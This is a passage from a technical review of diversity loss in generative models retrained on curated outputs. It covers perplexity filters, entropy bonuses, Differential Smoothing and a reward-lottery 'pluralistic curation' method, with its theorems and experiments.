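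When they instead trained Llama2-7B only on its own latest outputs, the entropy of word use within its texts fell about 7.5% from its starting value, and its HellaSwag accuracy fell about 23%, also relative to the start. With the perplexity filter, entropy stayed about as high as with random human documents, and HellaSwag accuracy was slightly higher. The filter also produced the least concentrated next-token predictions of all the methods tested.

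The difference comes mainly from the pool. Nearly all the documents the perplexity filter selected were human-written, so the model was in effect training on reference data. The result is useful because the filter found the human text without labels, which are becoming harder to obtain on the web. But it shows little about a closed loop such as Mitchell's, which has no human text to find.

A second experiment by Gambetta and colleagues better isolates the effect of surprise. They sorted 10,000 documents generated by the original Llama2-7B into ten groups by perplexity, and did the same with 10,000 human-written documents. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on each of the 20 groups. In both sets, training on groups with higher perplexity concentrated the next-token predictions less. The experiment covers only one round, and all its machine-written documents came from the original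 model, whose outputs still varied widely in perplexity. The two studies are therefore compatible. Surprise can distinguish better from worse training texts at the start, but a closed loop may destroy that signal in its first round.

The two filters also differ in how much computation and model access they need. Perplexity requires running the current model over the whole pool in every round, and developers who use a closed model through an online service often can't see the probabilities. The match-length score takes less than 10 milliseconds for a 1,500-word document. Another weakness of perplexity is that random strings of words would score very high. Gambetta and colleagues had none in their pool, but they suggest an upper limit on perplexity to exclude them.

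### Variety within a document and between documents

Match length measures variety within a document, so it can miss collapse in a curated retraining loop, which concerns how probability is spread over different outputs. For example, a thousand copies of one varied essay would all score well, though the collection contains only one text.

Mitchell's measurements show that diversity within documents and diversity between them can move in opposite directions. He measured the latter with Self-BLEU, which is higher when documents share more word sequences with each other. At generation 6 it was 0.086 with the text-only filter, 0.075 with random selection and 0.060 with the filter on model probabilities. The text-only filter therefore produced the least diversity between documents, although it did best within them. The difference is small but statistically significant, and Mitchell considers it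 a drawback of the method. He suggests removing near-duplicate documents before applying the filter, but did not test the combination.

Neither kind of variety ensures that every type of text survives. Creative and conversational texts tend to score higher on match length than scientific ones, so an unrestricted filter would favour them. Mitchell avoided this with his quota of ten documents per domain, so a person's decision, rather than the entropy score, kept scientific text in the training set.

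Gambetta and colleagues drew their human documents from Wikipedia, BBC news and abstracts of computational linguistics papers, without setting quotas. Fewer than 100 of the 1,000 documents in each round came from Wikipedia, because the model already predicted Wikipedia text well. News and abstracts alternated, because training on one made the model better at predicting it in the next round. The filter therefore favours whatever the model currently predicts badly. This could help a group whose texts the model is getting worse at predicting, provided those texts are still in the pool, but little of the plain encyclopedic prose that another group might value would be used in training.

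### Entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also makes a model's outputs less diverse. The developer updates one model thousands of times, making its better-scoring outputs more likely and the others less likely. The following experiments are single training runs of this kind, so they test the bonus under a related pressure toward less diversity, but not over successive generations retrained on selected outputs.

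In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) trained a 200-million-parameter model to compose chess positions. A position earned a reward of 1 if it had a single winning solution that a chess engine recognised only after a deep search. Other legal positions earned 0, and illegal ones earned −2. The researchers added an entropy bonus to stop the model from repeating itself.

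With bonus coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02, the reward rose towards 1 while entropy fell almost to zero, because the model had learned to repeat one acceptable puzzle. Later in training it produced mostly illegal positions. A coefficient of 0.04 kept entropy up, but the average reward never exceeded 0, and the model put implausibly many pieces on the board.

The failure at 0.04 resembles the flood of poor outputs in the ideal calculation, but that calculation doesn't predict the failure at the lower values. All acceptable puzzles had the same reward, so any positive bonus would spread the model evenly over them at the ideal fixed point. Real training moves in small steps based on samples and can get stuck long before it reaches that point.

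Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that, for standard methods, the size of the training update shrinks in proportion to the probability left on other outcomes. A model that almost always does one thing can therefore get stuck, because training barely moves it away from that behavior.

Arora and colleagues ran their test in a maze with a 4-million-parameter network, not a language model. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, retreating to a nearby safe square earned 0.4, and hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0. The network at first reached the goal only about a fifth of the time, so retreating earned more reward on average than trying for the goal. They tried a range of entropy bonus coefficients with two standard training methods, and none of them preserved any success at the task. The network nearly always ended up going straight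 to the safe square. With one method and the largest coefficient, 1, it instead hit a wall or ran out of time on every attempt.

This sweep used only one reward for the safe square, 0.4. With a reward of 0.2 and no bonus, the network kept some ability to reach the goal. A different objective did work at higher safe rewards. It rewards the logarithm of the success probability, so it pushes harder as success becomes rarer.

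An entropy bonus can work better if it is adjusted during training. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, on about 17,000 problems. They increased the bonus whenever the model's entropy was below its starting level and reduced it otherwise. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, kept rising and ended higher than in a run without the bonus.

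The adaptive bonus did not help on every task. The run with it averaged 45.4% on five mathematics tests, compared with 44.1% to 45.0% for three runs without it. On programming problems, the run with the bonus scored 6.3%, and the runs without it scored between 7.9% and 12.4%. Jin and colleagues found that entropy closely tracks the diversity of a model's answers but does not reliably predict performance, because its correlation with performance ranges from strongly negative to positive depending on the test.

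They also traced the loss of entropy to training on answers that scored at or above the average for their question. When they trained only on these answers, the model's entropy ended at 0.015, compared with 0.88 when they trained only on answers at or below the average, though the latter gave lower accuracy on several tests. A curated retraining loop resembles the first case because it learns only from selected outputs. Developers who train on a dataset that contains only selected outputs, such as JourneyDB, could not add the rejected ones.

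### Rewarding variety only among correct answers

An ordinary entropy bonus makes all rare answers more likely, including wrong ones. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the bonus only to correct answers and gives rarer wrong answers a larger penalty.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer a probability of 40% and another 4%. If standard reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β rewards both, it raises both probabilities in the same proportion, so their ratio stays at 10 to 1. But training can reward only the answers that the model produces, and the rarer one may never come up. In that case only the common answer gains probability, and the ratio grows.

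Differential Smoothing subtracts γ · log π₀ from the reward of each correct answer, where π₀ is the answer's probability under the starting model. If β is the weight of the KL penalty, the final probabilities of correct answers are proportional to π₀^(1−γ/β). Suppose one correct answer starts out 10 times as likely as another. If γ is half of β, that ratio falls to √10, or about 3.2. If γ equals β, the two answers become equally likely.

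Gai and colleagues prove that for every setting of an ordinary entropy bonus, some setting of their method is at least as good in both accuracy and variety among correct answers, while staying within the same distance of the starting model. The proof assumes that the developer knows the right reward for every answer. Their method has an advantage because an ordinary bonus also flattens the distribution over wrong answers, which moves the model away from its starting point without improving accuracy or variety among correct answers.

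In experiments on mathematics, Differential Smoothing raised the success rate with one attempt per problem by 0.2% to 2.9% over standard training. With 64 attempts, at least one of which had to be right, the gain was 0.5% to 6.7%. Testing with a very large number of attempts shows whether training has removed correct answers that the starting model could find. In one comparison with 8,192 attempts, the model given standard training scored 3.8 points below the starting model, while the one trained with Differential Smoothing scored 1.6 points above it.

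Gai and colleagues also tested when an ordinary entropy bonus helps, measuring its effect on the success rate with eight attempts.

| Task | Average number of correct solutions per problem | Effect of an ordinary entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

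In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers into an equation that yields a target. The bonus helped only where problems had many solutions. Four tasks is a small sample, but the pattern fits the idea that general variety is worth the loss in accuracy only when there are many good outputs.

A program can decide what counts as correct in arithmetic, but when there are several groups of curators, they disagree about what counts as correct. If the reward marked rhymed poems as correct and free verse as wrong, Differential Smoothing would increase the variety of rhymed poems and reduce the probability of rare kinds of free verse more than standard training does. It ties diversity to the chosen reward more closely than the other entropy methods here do. This is a strength when everyone accepts the reward, but it makes the method worse for coverage when they don't.

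### Rejecting puzzles that are too similar

After the entropy bonus had failed, Feng and colleagues withheld the reward from any puzzle that resembled others. To earn a reward of 1, a puzzle now had to pass three filters as well as the quality checks:

- its board had to differ from those of other acceptable puzzles, in the current batch and in a store of earlier ones, by at least six edits, roughly six changed pieces;
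- its solution had to differ from theirs;
- the model's average uncertainty while composing it had to exceed a threshold.

This works like a crowding penalty that has a sharp cut-off and also takes earlier outputs into account. Unlike the entropy bonus, the third filter gives no extra reward for entropy above the threshold, so cluttering the board does less to raise the model's reward.

The experimenters added the filters one at a time. The entropy threshold alone slowed the loss of variety but did not stabilise training. Adding the board filter gave the first stable run, but the model then learned to pass it by varying pieces irrelevant to the puzzle while repeating the same tactic. When the experimenters also compared solutions, training remained stable for 5,000 steps and the puzzles were both acceptable and varied. In longer runs, reward and entropy began to swing in opposite directions.

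Variety also required continued training. When Feng and colleagues froze the model and kept sampling from it, the rate of new acceptable puzzles fell towards zero as the store filled. When they continued training it, the model kept moving to kinds of puzzle it had not yet used.

To keep the boards realistic, the experimenters penalised distance from the original model, mixed in puzzles from Lichess, a chess website, and gave no reward to boards with more pieces of a kind than a normal game starts with. That last rule cut the share of puzzles with too many pieces of a kind from over 30% to about 5%. After reinforcement learning, 2.5% of the model's positions met the quality criteria, up from 0.22% before and slightly above the 2.1% in the Lichess collection.

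Eight strong players rated a sample of the puzzles for creativity on a scale from 0 to 3. The automatically selected puzzles averaged 2.10, compared with 1.70 for Lichess puzzles and 2.39 for puzzles from chess books. Each sample had only ten puzzles, and the experimenters had picked the ones with the highest scores for counter-intuitiveness.

Used by itself, the board filter had rewarded differences that don't matter to anyone solving a puzzle, and the experimenters discovered this only by looking at the boards. The corrected filters still rely on a single definition of a good puzzle. Positions with several winning solutions earn a reward of 0 before the filters apply, so a player who enjoys them would gain nothing from the added variety.

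## Choosing the deciding reward by lot: what is proved

Temperatures, kernels and entropy bonuses all base every selection on a single reward. Falahati and colleagues propose pluralistic curation, which picks one of two reward functions at random for each selection. With probability q, it uses the first group's reward r_1, and with probability 1 − q, the second group's reward r_2. The share q can represent how many users belong to each group, or a policy decision about how much influence each group should have. They prove that, under certain conditions, outputs that each group values survive any number of rounds without outside data.

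### The update rule

Each lottery picks one reward to score a whole pool of K candidates. The rest of the round works as before. For large pools, the new distribution is

p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) · [q · e^(r_1(x)) / Z_1 + (1 − q) · e^(r_2(x)) / Z_2],

where Z_1 and Z_2 are the averages of e^(r_1) and e^(r_2) under the current model. Multiplying every probability by e^r and rescaling is called an exponential tilt. The next model is therefore a weighted average of two tilted models: the one that the first group would have produced alone, and the one that the second group would have produced alone.

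Suppose each of the two groups of poetry readers gives its own kind of poem a reward of 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) and the other kind 0. A reader choosing between one poem of each kind then picks the favoured kind 10 times out of 11. Suppose also that the rhyme readers decide 70% of the selections and the model starts with equal amounts of rhymed poems and free verse. Z_1 and Z_2 are then both 5.5, so a rhymed poem has weight (0.7 · 10 + 0.3 · 1)/5.5 = 1.33 and a free-verse poem has weight 0.67. After one round, 66% of the poems rhyme. The figures for this example, here and below, are calculated from the update rule, not measured.

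### Why a lottery can keep two favourites when a combined reward keeps one

If a developer instead adds the two rewards, weighted by the groups' shares, and selects by the total, the collapse theorem applies, because the total is a single reward. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related point about reinforcement learning. Averaging several reward functions, a standard way to combine objectives known as linear scalarisation, gives a single reward function, for which the best policy is deterministic. In the poetry example, the combined reward is 1.61 for rhymed poems and 0.69 for free verse, so the ratio of rhymed poems to free verse grows by a factor of 2.5 in every round, however rare free verse has become.

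With the lottery, a poem's weight depends on how rare its kind is. Suppose free verse has fallen to 1% of the model's output, but its readers still decide 30% of the selections. Whenever a free-verse poem appears in one of their pools, the pool contains few other poems they like as much, so Z_2 is low and the poem's weight is high. The weight here is 2.8, so free verse almost triples its share in the next round. As free verse becomes common again, Z_2 rises and the weight falls.

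Each group in effect has a fixed budget of picks, which it uses on whatever the model currently produces. Economists have studied the same arrangement for public spending. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (2025) describes a procedure called proportional response, in which each participant repeatedly divides a fixed budget among projects according to how much benefit each has just provided. A participant's budget stays the same even if few others want the same projects.

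There is also a close match in finance, and it reveals what the loop maximises. An investor who wants the fastest long-run growth should choose the portfolio with the highest average logarithm of return. The information theorist Thomas Cover found a simple way to compute it, which *Variance Reduction Methods for Dirichlet Expectations* (2026) restates: repeatedly multiply each asset's share by the average of its return divided by the whole portfolio's return. Replace the assets with outputs, the random market conditions with the lottery, and the returns with e^(r_1) and e^(r_2), and this becomes the large-pool update exactly. Cover's convergence result then says that, for a finite set of outputs that all start with positive probability, the quantity

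q · log Z_1 + (1 − q) · log Z_2

rises towards its highest possible value. Because the logarithm falls steeply near zero, the loop can't easily leave one group with almost nothing it likes. Chu and Li (2026), in *Multiplicative Gradient Method for Log-Homogeneous Optimization*, give a general framework for updates of this type that recovers known error guarantees for such portfolios and for certain markets.

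### One lottery for each pool, or one for each candidate

The protection depends on using one reward to score the whole pool. In the model of Zhao and colleagues, the noise representing raters' differing tastes is instead independent for each candidate. In the poetry example, this is like having a different, randomly chosen reader score each poem and then selecting by those scores. In a large pool, selection then depends only on each poem's average e^r, which is 0.7 · 10 + 0.3 · 1 = 7.3 for rhymed poems and 3.7 for free verse. The ratio of rhymed poems to free verse therefore almost doubles in every round.

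The table shows the percentage of free verse under each rule.

| Rounds | Lottery for each pool | Combined reward | Lottery for each candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33.6% | 28.5% | 33.6% |
| 5 | 25.7% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 25.6% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Long run | 25.6% | 0% | 0% |

All three columns have the same readers and the same 70:30 split of influence. The collapse theorem of Zhao and colleagues and the survival theorem of Falahati and colleagues describe different ways of collecting judgements, so they don't contradict each other. A service that shows four images to one user and asks for a favourite is close to the first column. A pipeline that collects one score per image from different raters, then selects by score, is closer to the last, and varied tastes among the raters would not prevent collapse. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their finite-pool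 results hold when the noise differs between outputs, as it does here, and think that strong enough disagreement might prevent the loop from converging.

### Basins and leakage

Real rewards seldom sort outputs into two uniform kinds, so the theorem of Falahati and colleagues concerns basins. A group's basin is the set of outputs whose reward is within a small margin ε of the highest reward that group gives to anything. The theorem assumes that:

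- both rewards are bounded;
- the basins don't overlap, and the starting model gives both a positive probability;
- every output outside the basins has a weight of at most some number ρ below 1, in every round (this is called outside domination);
- outputs in one group's basin score clearly lower under the other group's reward. Under r_1, outputs in the second basin are at least Δ_1 − ε below the maximum, and Δ_2 plays the same role for r_2.

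The gaps determine the leakage, the extent to which one group's reward also favours outputs in the other group's basin. Falahati and colleagues measure it by

κ_1 = e^(−(Δ_1 − 2ε)) and κ_2 = e^(−(Δ_2 − 2ε)).

If κ_1 is 0.1, the first group's reward boosts outputs in the second basin at most a tenth as much as outputs in its own basin.

The proof has three steps. Outside domination makes the probability outside both basins shrink by at least the factor ρ in each round, so it goes to zero. Let a be the first basin's share of the model's output. Once almost nothing is left outside, the first group's picks land in its own basin at least a fraction a/(a + κ_1 · (1 − a)) of the time, and these picks alone give the first basin a new share of at least

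q · a/(a + κ_1 · (1 − a)).

The denominator is smaller than q whenever a is below (q − κ_1)/(1 − κ_1), so a share below that level must grow. The same argument for the second basin gives a ceiling, and in the long run

(q − κ_1)/(1 − κ_1) ≤ a ≤ q/(1 − κ_2).

This rules out collapse onto one basin if q is greater than κ_1 and 1 − q is greater than κ_2. With q = 0.7 and both leakage factors at 0.1, the first basin's share ends up between 67% and 78%. As the leakage goes to zero, both bounds approach q. The bounds don't show that the share settles on a single value.

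### The exact share when each basin is uniform

Falahati and colleagues also consider the plateau case, in which each reward is constant within each basin. The two kinds of poem are an example, with leakage factors κ_1 = e^(−Δ_1) and κ_2 = e^(−Δ_2). For this case, Falahati and colleagues prove that outputs within a basin keep their original relative proportions, and they apply the bounds above to the split between basins.

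The exact split takes only a little algebra. It is a calculation from their update rule, not one of their theorems. At rest, both basins must have weight 1. Write A for q/(a + κ_1 · (1 − a)) and B for (1 − q)/(κ_2 · a + 1 − a). The two conditions are A + κ_2 · B = 1 and κ_1 · A + B = 1. Solving them for A and B, and then for a, gives

a = q/(1 − κ_2) − (1 − q) · κ_1/(1 − κ_1)

when this lies between 0 and 1. Outside that range, one basin disappears. Cover's result guarantees that the share converges to this value in the plateau case, whatever the starting split.

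With both leakage factors at 0.1, q = 0.7 gives a final split of 74:26 instead of 70:30. The majority gets more than its share of the picks because its poems dominate the pools. At that split, 23% of the free-verse readers' picks go to rhymed poems, often because the pool has little else, while only 3% of the rhyme readers' picks go to free verse.

The next table gives the minority's long-run share of the output when both groups have the same leakage factor.

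| Minority's share of picks | No leakage | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.3 | κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 37.8% | 31.4% | 20% |
| 30% | 30% | 25.6% | 12.9% | 0% |
| 20% | 20% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.1% | 0% | 0% |

A group loses its basin if its share of the picks is below κ/(1 + κ), which is about 9% for κ = 0.1, 23% for κ = 0.3 and a third for κ = 0.5. If each group's preference is as mild as the curator's in the first two-output example, with a reward gap of 0.1, a group needs at least 47.5% of the picks to keep its favourite. The lottery works best for groups that disagree strongly, because a group that barely prefers its own outputs doesn't pick them consistently enough to keep them.

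The scale of the rewards also matters. Doubling the temperature halves every reward gap, which raises κ from 0.1 to 0.32 and the minimum share from 9% to 24%. A higher temperature can therefore remove a minority that would otherwise have survived, whereas under a single reward it only slows collapse.

### Small pools can undo the protection

These results all use the large-pool formula. With small pools, a minority may disappear even if there is no leakage at all.

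Suppose free verse has become very rare, with probability s. A pool of K poems then contains a free-verse poem with probability about K · s. If the free-verse readers decide a share q of the selections and always pick free verse when they see it, its probability after the next round is about q · K · s. Free verse therefore recovers only if q is greater than 1/K. Leakage raises this threshold further, as the exact formula for the selection weight shows.

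| Pool size (K) | Minimum share, no leakage | Minimum share, κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | 17% |
| 100 | 1% | 9.9% |
| Very large | 0% | 9.1% |

With pairs and equal leakage, the lottery does not protect the minority's kind. Only pairs with one poem of each kind can change the proportions, and the majority's kind wins more than half of those pairs in every round. With q = 0.7 and κ = 0.1, it wins 66% of them, so free verse eventually dies out. Pools of four, as in Midjourney, would remove a group with a fifth of the picks even if the two groups had nothing in common.

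The error bound that Falahati and colleagues prove for finite pools is too loose to guarantee anything for a pool of four. They also note that the part of the proof about outputs outside the basins would need a separate assumption for finite pools. A developer who relies on the survival theorem should therefore use pools much larger than the inverse of the smallest group's share. This conflicts with the advice for a single reward, where small pools help because they slow the narrowing.

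### When a compromise takes over

Suppose the model can also write loosely rhymed poems, which are neither group's favourite but acceptable to both. Let each group decide half of the selections, and let each rate the other's favourite Δ below its own and the compromise δ below its own. When rhymed and free verse each have half the output, Z_1 and Z_2 both equal (1 + e^(−Δ))/2 times the highest value of e^r. The weight of the compromise is then

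2 · e^(−δ) / (1 + e^(−Δ)),

which is above 1 whenever

δ < ln(2/(1 + e^(−Δ))).

For large Δ the threshold is ln 2, or about 0.69. At this threshold, a reader would choose the favourite over the compromise two times out of three, but the compromise would still keep its share of the output because it gets half-strength support from both groups, while each favourite gets full support from only one. Below the threshold, the compromise takes over completely. Once it makes up nearly all the output, the weight of each pure form is (1 + e^(−Δ))/2 divided by e^(−δ), which is below 1 under the same condition.

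With Δ = 2.3, as in the poetry example, the threshold is 0.60. If the loosely rhymed poems score 0.5 below each favourite, their share initially grows by 10% a round, and eventually both rhymed poems and free verse disappear.

More groups make this easier. With ten equal groups that care little for each other's favourites, the threshold approaches ln 10, about 2.3, so an output that each group would choose over its own favourite only one time in eleven could take over the model.

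The outside domination assumption excludes this case. The compromise lies outside both basins (as long as δ is greater than ε) and has a weight above 1, whereas the theorem requires every weight outside the basins to stay below 1. Falahati and colleagues describe the assumption as a completeness condition, meaning that the basins must include every region the selection rule reinforces. They call an output that violates it an additional compromise basin, to be added to the analysis. Adding it is consistent, but it means that the two-basin theorem can't predict whether a given pair of groups will end up with two favourites or one compromise, which depends on what else the model can produce.

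The condition is also hard to check in advance, because the weights change with the model from round to round. If the rewards vary smoothly, the condition is demanding even in the first round. Outputs just outside the first basin have a reward only slightly more than ε below the maximum, so their weight is close to or above q · e^(−ε) times the maximum of e^(r_1), divided by Z_1. For this to be below 1 when q = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the starting model's average of e^(r_1) must exceed 45% of its maximum. The proof would also work if the condition held only from a later round onwards, but it would first need an argument that the model reaches a state where the condition holds.

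Whether a takeover is a failure depends on the aim. If both groups are nearly as happy with loosely rhymed poems, each still has something it values. But rhyme readers who want strict rhyme have lost it, even though they decided half of all selections. In his master's thesis, *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models*, Falahati (2026) treats such outcomes as a problem of mechanism design, the study of rules for turning many people's preferences into one result. He argues that the way preferences are combined determines whether a model collapses, compromises or stays pluralistic.

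### How much variety survives

Falahati and colleagues express diversity as variance of reward. If the final model gives the first basin a share a, then the variance of each reward r_i is at least

a · (1 − a) · (Δ_i − 2ε)²,

provided that Δ_i is greater than 2ε. The proof splits the variance into the part within each basin and the part between them, then drops the part within. What remains is positive whenever both basins survive, in contrast to the single-reward loop, whose reward variance goes to zero. For the 74:26 split with Δ = 2.3, the bound is about 1.0.

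This variance would be the same whether the model could write one rhymed poem and one free-verse poem or a thousand of each. It shows that the model hasn't converged on outputs that one group prefers, but it doesn't measure how many different outputs the model still produces.

A rough argument from the update rule shows that, in a finite set, only outputs with a weight of exactly 1 can survive in the long run. If each output is plotted as the point (e^(r_1), e^(r_2)), the outputs with weight 1 lie on a straight line and all the others lie below it. Unless there are ties or several points line up, at most two outputs can be on that line. With finely graded rewards, a lottery between two groups therefore ends with at most two outputs and an entropy of at most 1 bit, the state described earlier as coverage without diversity. Much more variety survives in the plateau case, but only because all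 the outputs in a basin tie for the highest reward, and variety would require the same kind of tie under a single reward.

Adding more groups helps a little. For M rewards with shares q_1 to q_M, the update becomes

p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) · [q_1 · e^(r_1(x)) / Z_1 + … + q_M · e^(r_M(x)) / Z_M],

and without ties it can keep up to M outputs. Falahati and colleagues extend their analysis to this case. If outside domination holds and the basins don't overlap, each basin's long-run share differs from its group's share of the picks by at most a constant times the largest leakage factor between any two groups. The constant depends on the smallest basin's final share, and the argument assumes that every basin keeps a positive share. It therefore shows where the shares end up if all groups survive, but not that they do. For two groups, the bounds given earlier establish survival as well.

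### The bargaining theorem

Falahati and colleagues interpret the final split as a bargain. In John Nash's theory, two parties should choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. A weighted version raises each party's gain to a power that represents its bargaining strength.

Let P_1 and P_2 be fixed distributions over outputs in the first and second basins, and consider the mixtures that draw from P_1 with probability α and from P_2 otherwise. A group's utility is its average reward. Its disagreement point, which is what it gets if bargaining fails, is its utility when the model produces only the other group's basin. The theorem states that, if each group prefers its own basin, the weighted Nash product with powers q and 1 − q has a unique maximum at α = q. The proof takes three lines:

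1. Average reward is linear in the mixture, so the groups' gains are α · G_1 and (1 − α) · G_2, where G_1 and G_2 are positive constants.
2. The weighted product is therefore a constant times α^q · (1 − α)^(1 − q).
3. The derivative of its logarithm, q/α − (1 − q)/(1 − α), is zero only at α = q, and the logarithm is concave, so this is the maximum.

In the plateau case with vanishing leakage, the retraining loop also converges to a share of q, so its end state is the Nash bargain. With leakage of 0.1, the end state differs from the bargain. For q = 0.7, the bargain is 70:30, while the loop gives 74:26.

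The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that q is fair. The bargaining strengths are the lottery probabilities that somebody chose beforehand, and the resulting split equals those probabilities. G_1 and G_2 drop out, so the result is the same however much each group cares about its poems. If a developer gives one group 95% of the picks, a 95:5 split is the weighted Nash bargain. The disagreement point is also unusual, because it combines each group's worst outcome on the line, and no single model could give both groups their worst outcome.

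The comparison also covers only mixtures of the two basins, whereas economists who study bargaining over lotteries usually allow every available outcome. *Fair mixing* (2017) does this for people who either like or dislike each outcome. Its Nash rule chooses the lottery that maximises the sum of the logarithms of each person's probability of getting a liked outcome. The retraining loop with large pools approaches the same rule when reward gaps are so large that e^r is practically zero for disliked outputs. The loop then has a fairness property that *Fair mixing* proposes as an axiom. If s out of n people with equal shares all like some output, their average probability of getting an output they like is at least s/n. This follows because no output's final weight exceeds 1.

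With graded rewards, the loop can eliminate a compromise that both groups would prefer. Suppose each poetry group decides half of the selections and gives a reward of 2.3 to its favourite kind of poem, 1.3 to loosely rhymed poems and 0 to the other group's favourite. An equal mixture of strict rhyme and free verse gives each group an average reward of 1.15, so both would do better with loosely rhymed poems alone, and a Nash bargain over all available outputs would choose those. In the loop, however, loosely rhymed poems have a weight of 0.67 when the other two kinds are equally common, so they lose a third of their probability in the next round and eventually disappear. The loop maximises the logarithm of the average of e^r, and the exponential emphasises very high rewards, so a mixture of the two favourites can score above a compromise that both groups prefer on average.

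## Choosing the deciding reward by lot: what the experiments found

Falahati and colleagues tested pluralistic curation in five retraining loops. In all but the one with text lengths, they compared it with a loop that uses only one reward.

| Outputs | Model | Rewards | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | Mixture of one, later two, bell-shaped clusters | Closeness to each of two points | 50 |
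| CIFAR-10 photographs | Flow model, which gradually turns noise into images | A classifier's probability for each of one to five classes | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same | Three reward models trained on human ratings | 25 |
| Texts | Small GPT-2-style model, about 30 million parameters | Closeness to each of two lengths | 20 |
| Responses to prompts | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters | Helpfulness and safety | 30 |

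They also iterated the update rule numerically, without training a model. Their tables give one number per setting with no error bars, and they mention fixed random seeds but no repeated runs, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

### Two preferred points

In the first experiment, each group's reward was minus the squared distance to its preferred point, which was (2, 2) for one group and (8, 8) for the other. The starting model was a bell-shaped distribution centred on the midpoint between them. In each round, the experimenters drew 100 candidates from the model, made 500 picks from them with replacement, and refitted the model to the picks. A separate lottery, with q = 0.5, chose the reward used for each pick.

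The model's outputs ended up in clusters, one near each preferred point. When the experimenters used only the first reward, the outputs narrowed to a small region around that group's preferred point.

The design made two clusters likely, because from the tenth round on the experimenters fitted a model with exactly two clusters, one for each reward. Developers of real generative models don't usually know how many groups there are, and they can't set aside a part of the model for each.

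The experimenters measured diversity by the variance of each reward, which comes almost entirely from the gap between the clusters. Two single points at the preferred positions would give a variance of 1,296. The large-pool formula predicts that each cluster narrows rapidly. At temperature 1, each round adds 2 to the inverse of a cluster's variance, so after 40 rounds the variance is at most 1/80. The loop therefore keeps outputs for both groups, but with very little variety for either.

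Falahati and colleagues then moved the preferred points closer together. At distances of 4 and 6, the model kept two separate clusters. Around distance 2, the reward variance dropped sharply, and at smaller distances the clusters merged into a single cluster between the two points.

The large-pool formula gives a similar answer. Suppose the model has settled at the midpoint between two preferred points a distance d apart. At temperature 1, an output that lies s away from the midpoint, towards either preferred point, has weight

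e^(−s²) · cosh(s·d),

where cosh(z) is the average of e^z and e^(−z). For small s this is above 1 only if d is greater than √2, or about 1.4, so below that distance the compromise is stable. The calculated reward variance is still only 0.38 at distance 1.5 but reaches 3.7 at distance 2, so a plot of it would show a steep change in that range.

The experimenters also varied q from 0.1 to 0.9, and the clusters' shares followed it closely. Reward variance was highest near q = 0.5, and they interpret this peak as maximal diversity. But the variance for any two fixed points peaks at an even split.

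### One to five image classes

The CIFAR-10 experiment followed the setup of Ferbach and colleagues, generating 50,000 images and keeping 2,500 in each round. Each group's reward for an image was a constant times the probability a classifier gave to that group's favourite class. When there were several groups, each pick used the reward of one group, chosen at random with equal probability.

The next table shows the results. Entropy is calculated with natural logarithms, so an even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.693. The fourth column, added for comparison, is the entropy of an even split among the rewarded classes only.

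| Rewarded classes | Fréchet inception distance | Class entropy | Even split among rewarded classes | Variance within classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 77.6 | 1.098 | 0.693 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 64.2 | 1.357 | 1.099 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 44.5 | 1.670 | 1.386 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 35.9 | 1.687 | 1.609 | 0.85 |

Each additional rewarded class lowered the Fréchet inception distance to real images and raised the class entropy. Both results are nearly automatic. A loop that rewards five classes will tend to produce all five, which gives higher entropy than producing one. The real collection has ten equally common classes, so a model that depicts more of them will usually be closer to it. Falahati and colleagues also report how far the class proportions are from an even split over all ten classes, but this figure always equals 2.303 minus the class entropy, so it adds no evidence.

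Some of the entropy comes from unrewarded classes. With two rewarded classes, the result is as spread out as an even split among three classes, though in theory the unrewarded classes should have disappeared. If the rewards had the scale of 5 that Ferbach and colleagues used for airplanes, an unrewarded class would lose about 99% of its share per round once the two rewarded classes dominated. The extra entropy may come from imperfect training or from images that the classifier can't place with confidence.

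The variance within classes is more informative, since it doesn't rise automatically with the number of classes. It rose from 0.05 with one reward to 0.72 with two. The theory doesn't explain this, because in the ideal loop a second group's reward hardly affects selection among images of the first group's class. If the increase is real, pluralistic curation preserves more variety in practice than the proofs imply, but establishing that would take repeated runs.

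Falahati and colleagues write in their lay summary that pluralistic selection can preserve diversity "while still improving the model". The table shows less damage than under a single reward, but it doesn't include the starting model, so it can't show whether the model improved.

### When one group has fewer picks

The experimenters also ran the two-class loop with unequal shares. The last column below shows what the entropy would be if each class's share of the images matched its share of the picks.

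| Share of picks for the second class | Fréchet inception distance | Class entropy | Entropy if shares matched picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100.0 | 0.032 | 0 |
| 10% | 90.1 | 0.010 | 0.325 |
| 20% | 85.3 | 0.113 | 0.500 |
| 30% | 83.2 | 0.036 | 0.611 |
| 40% | 80.2 | 0.791 | 0.673 |
| 50% | 77.6 | 1.098 | 0.693 |

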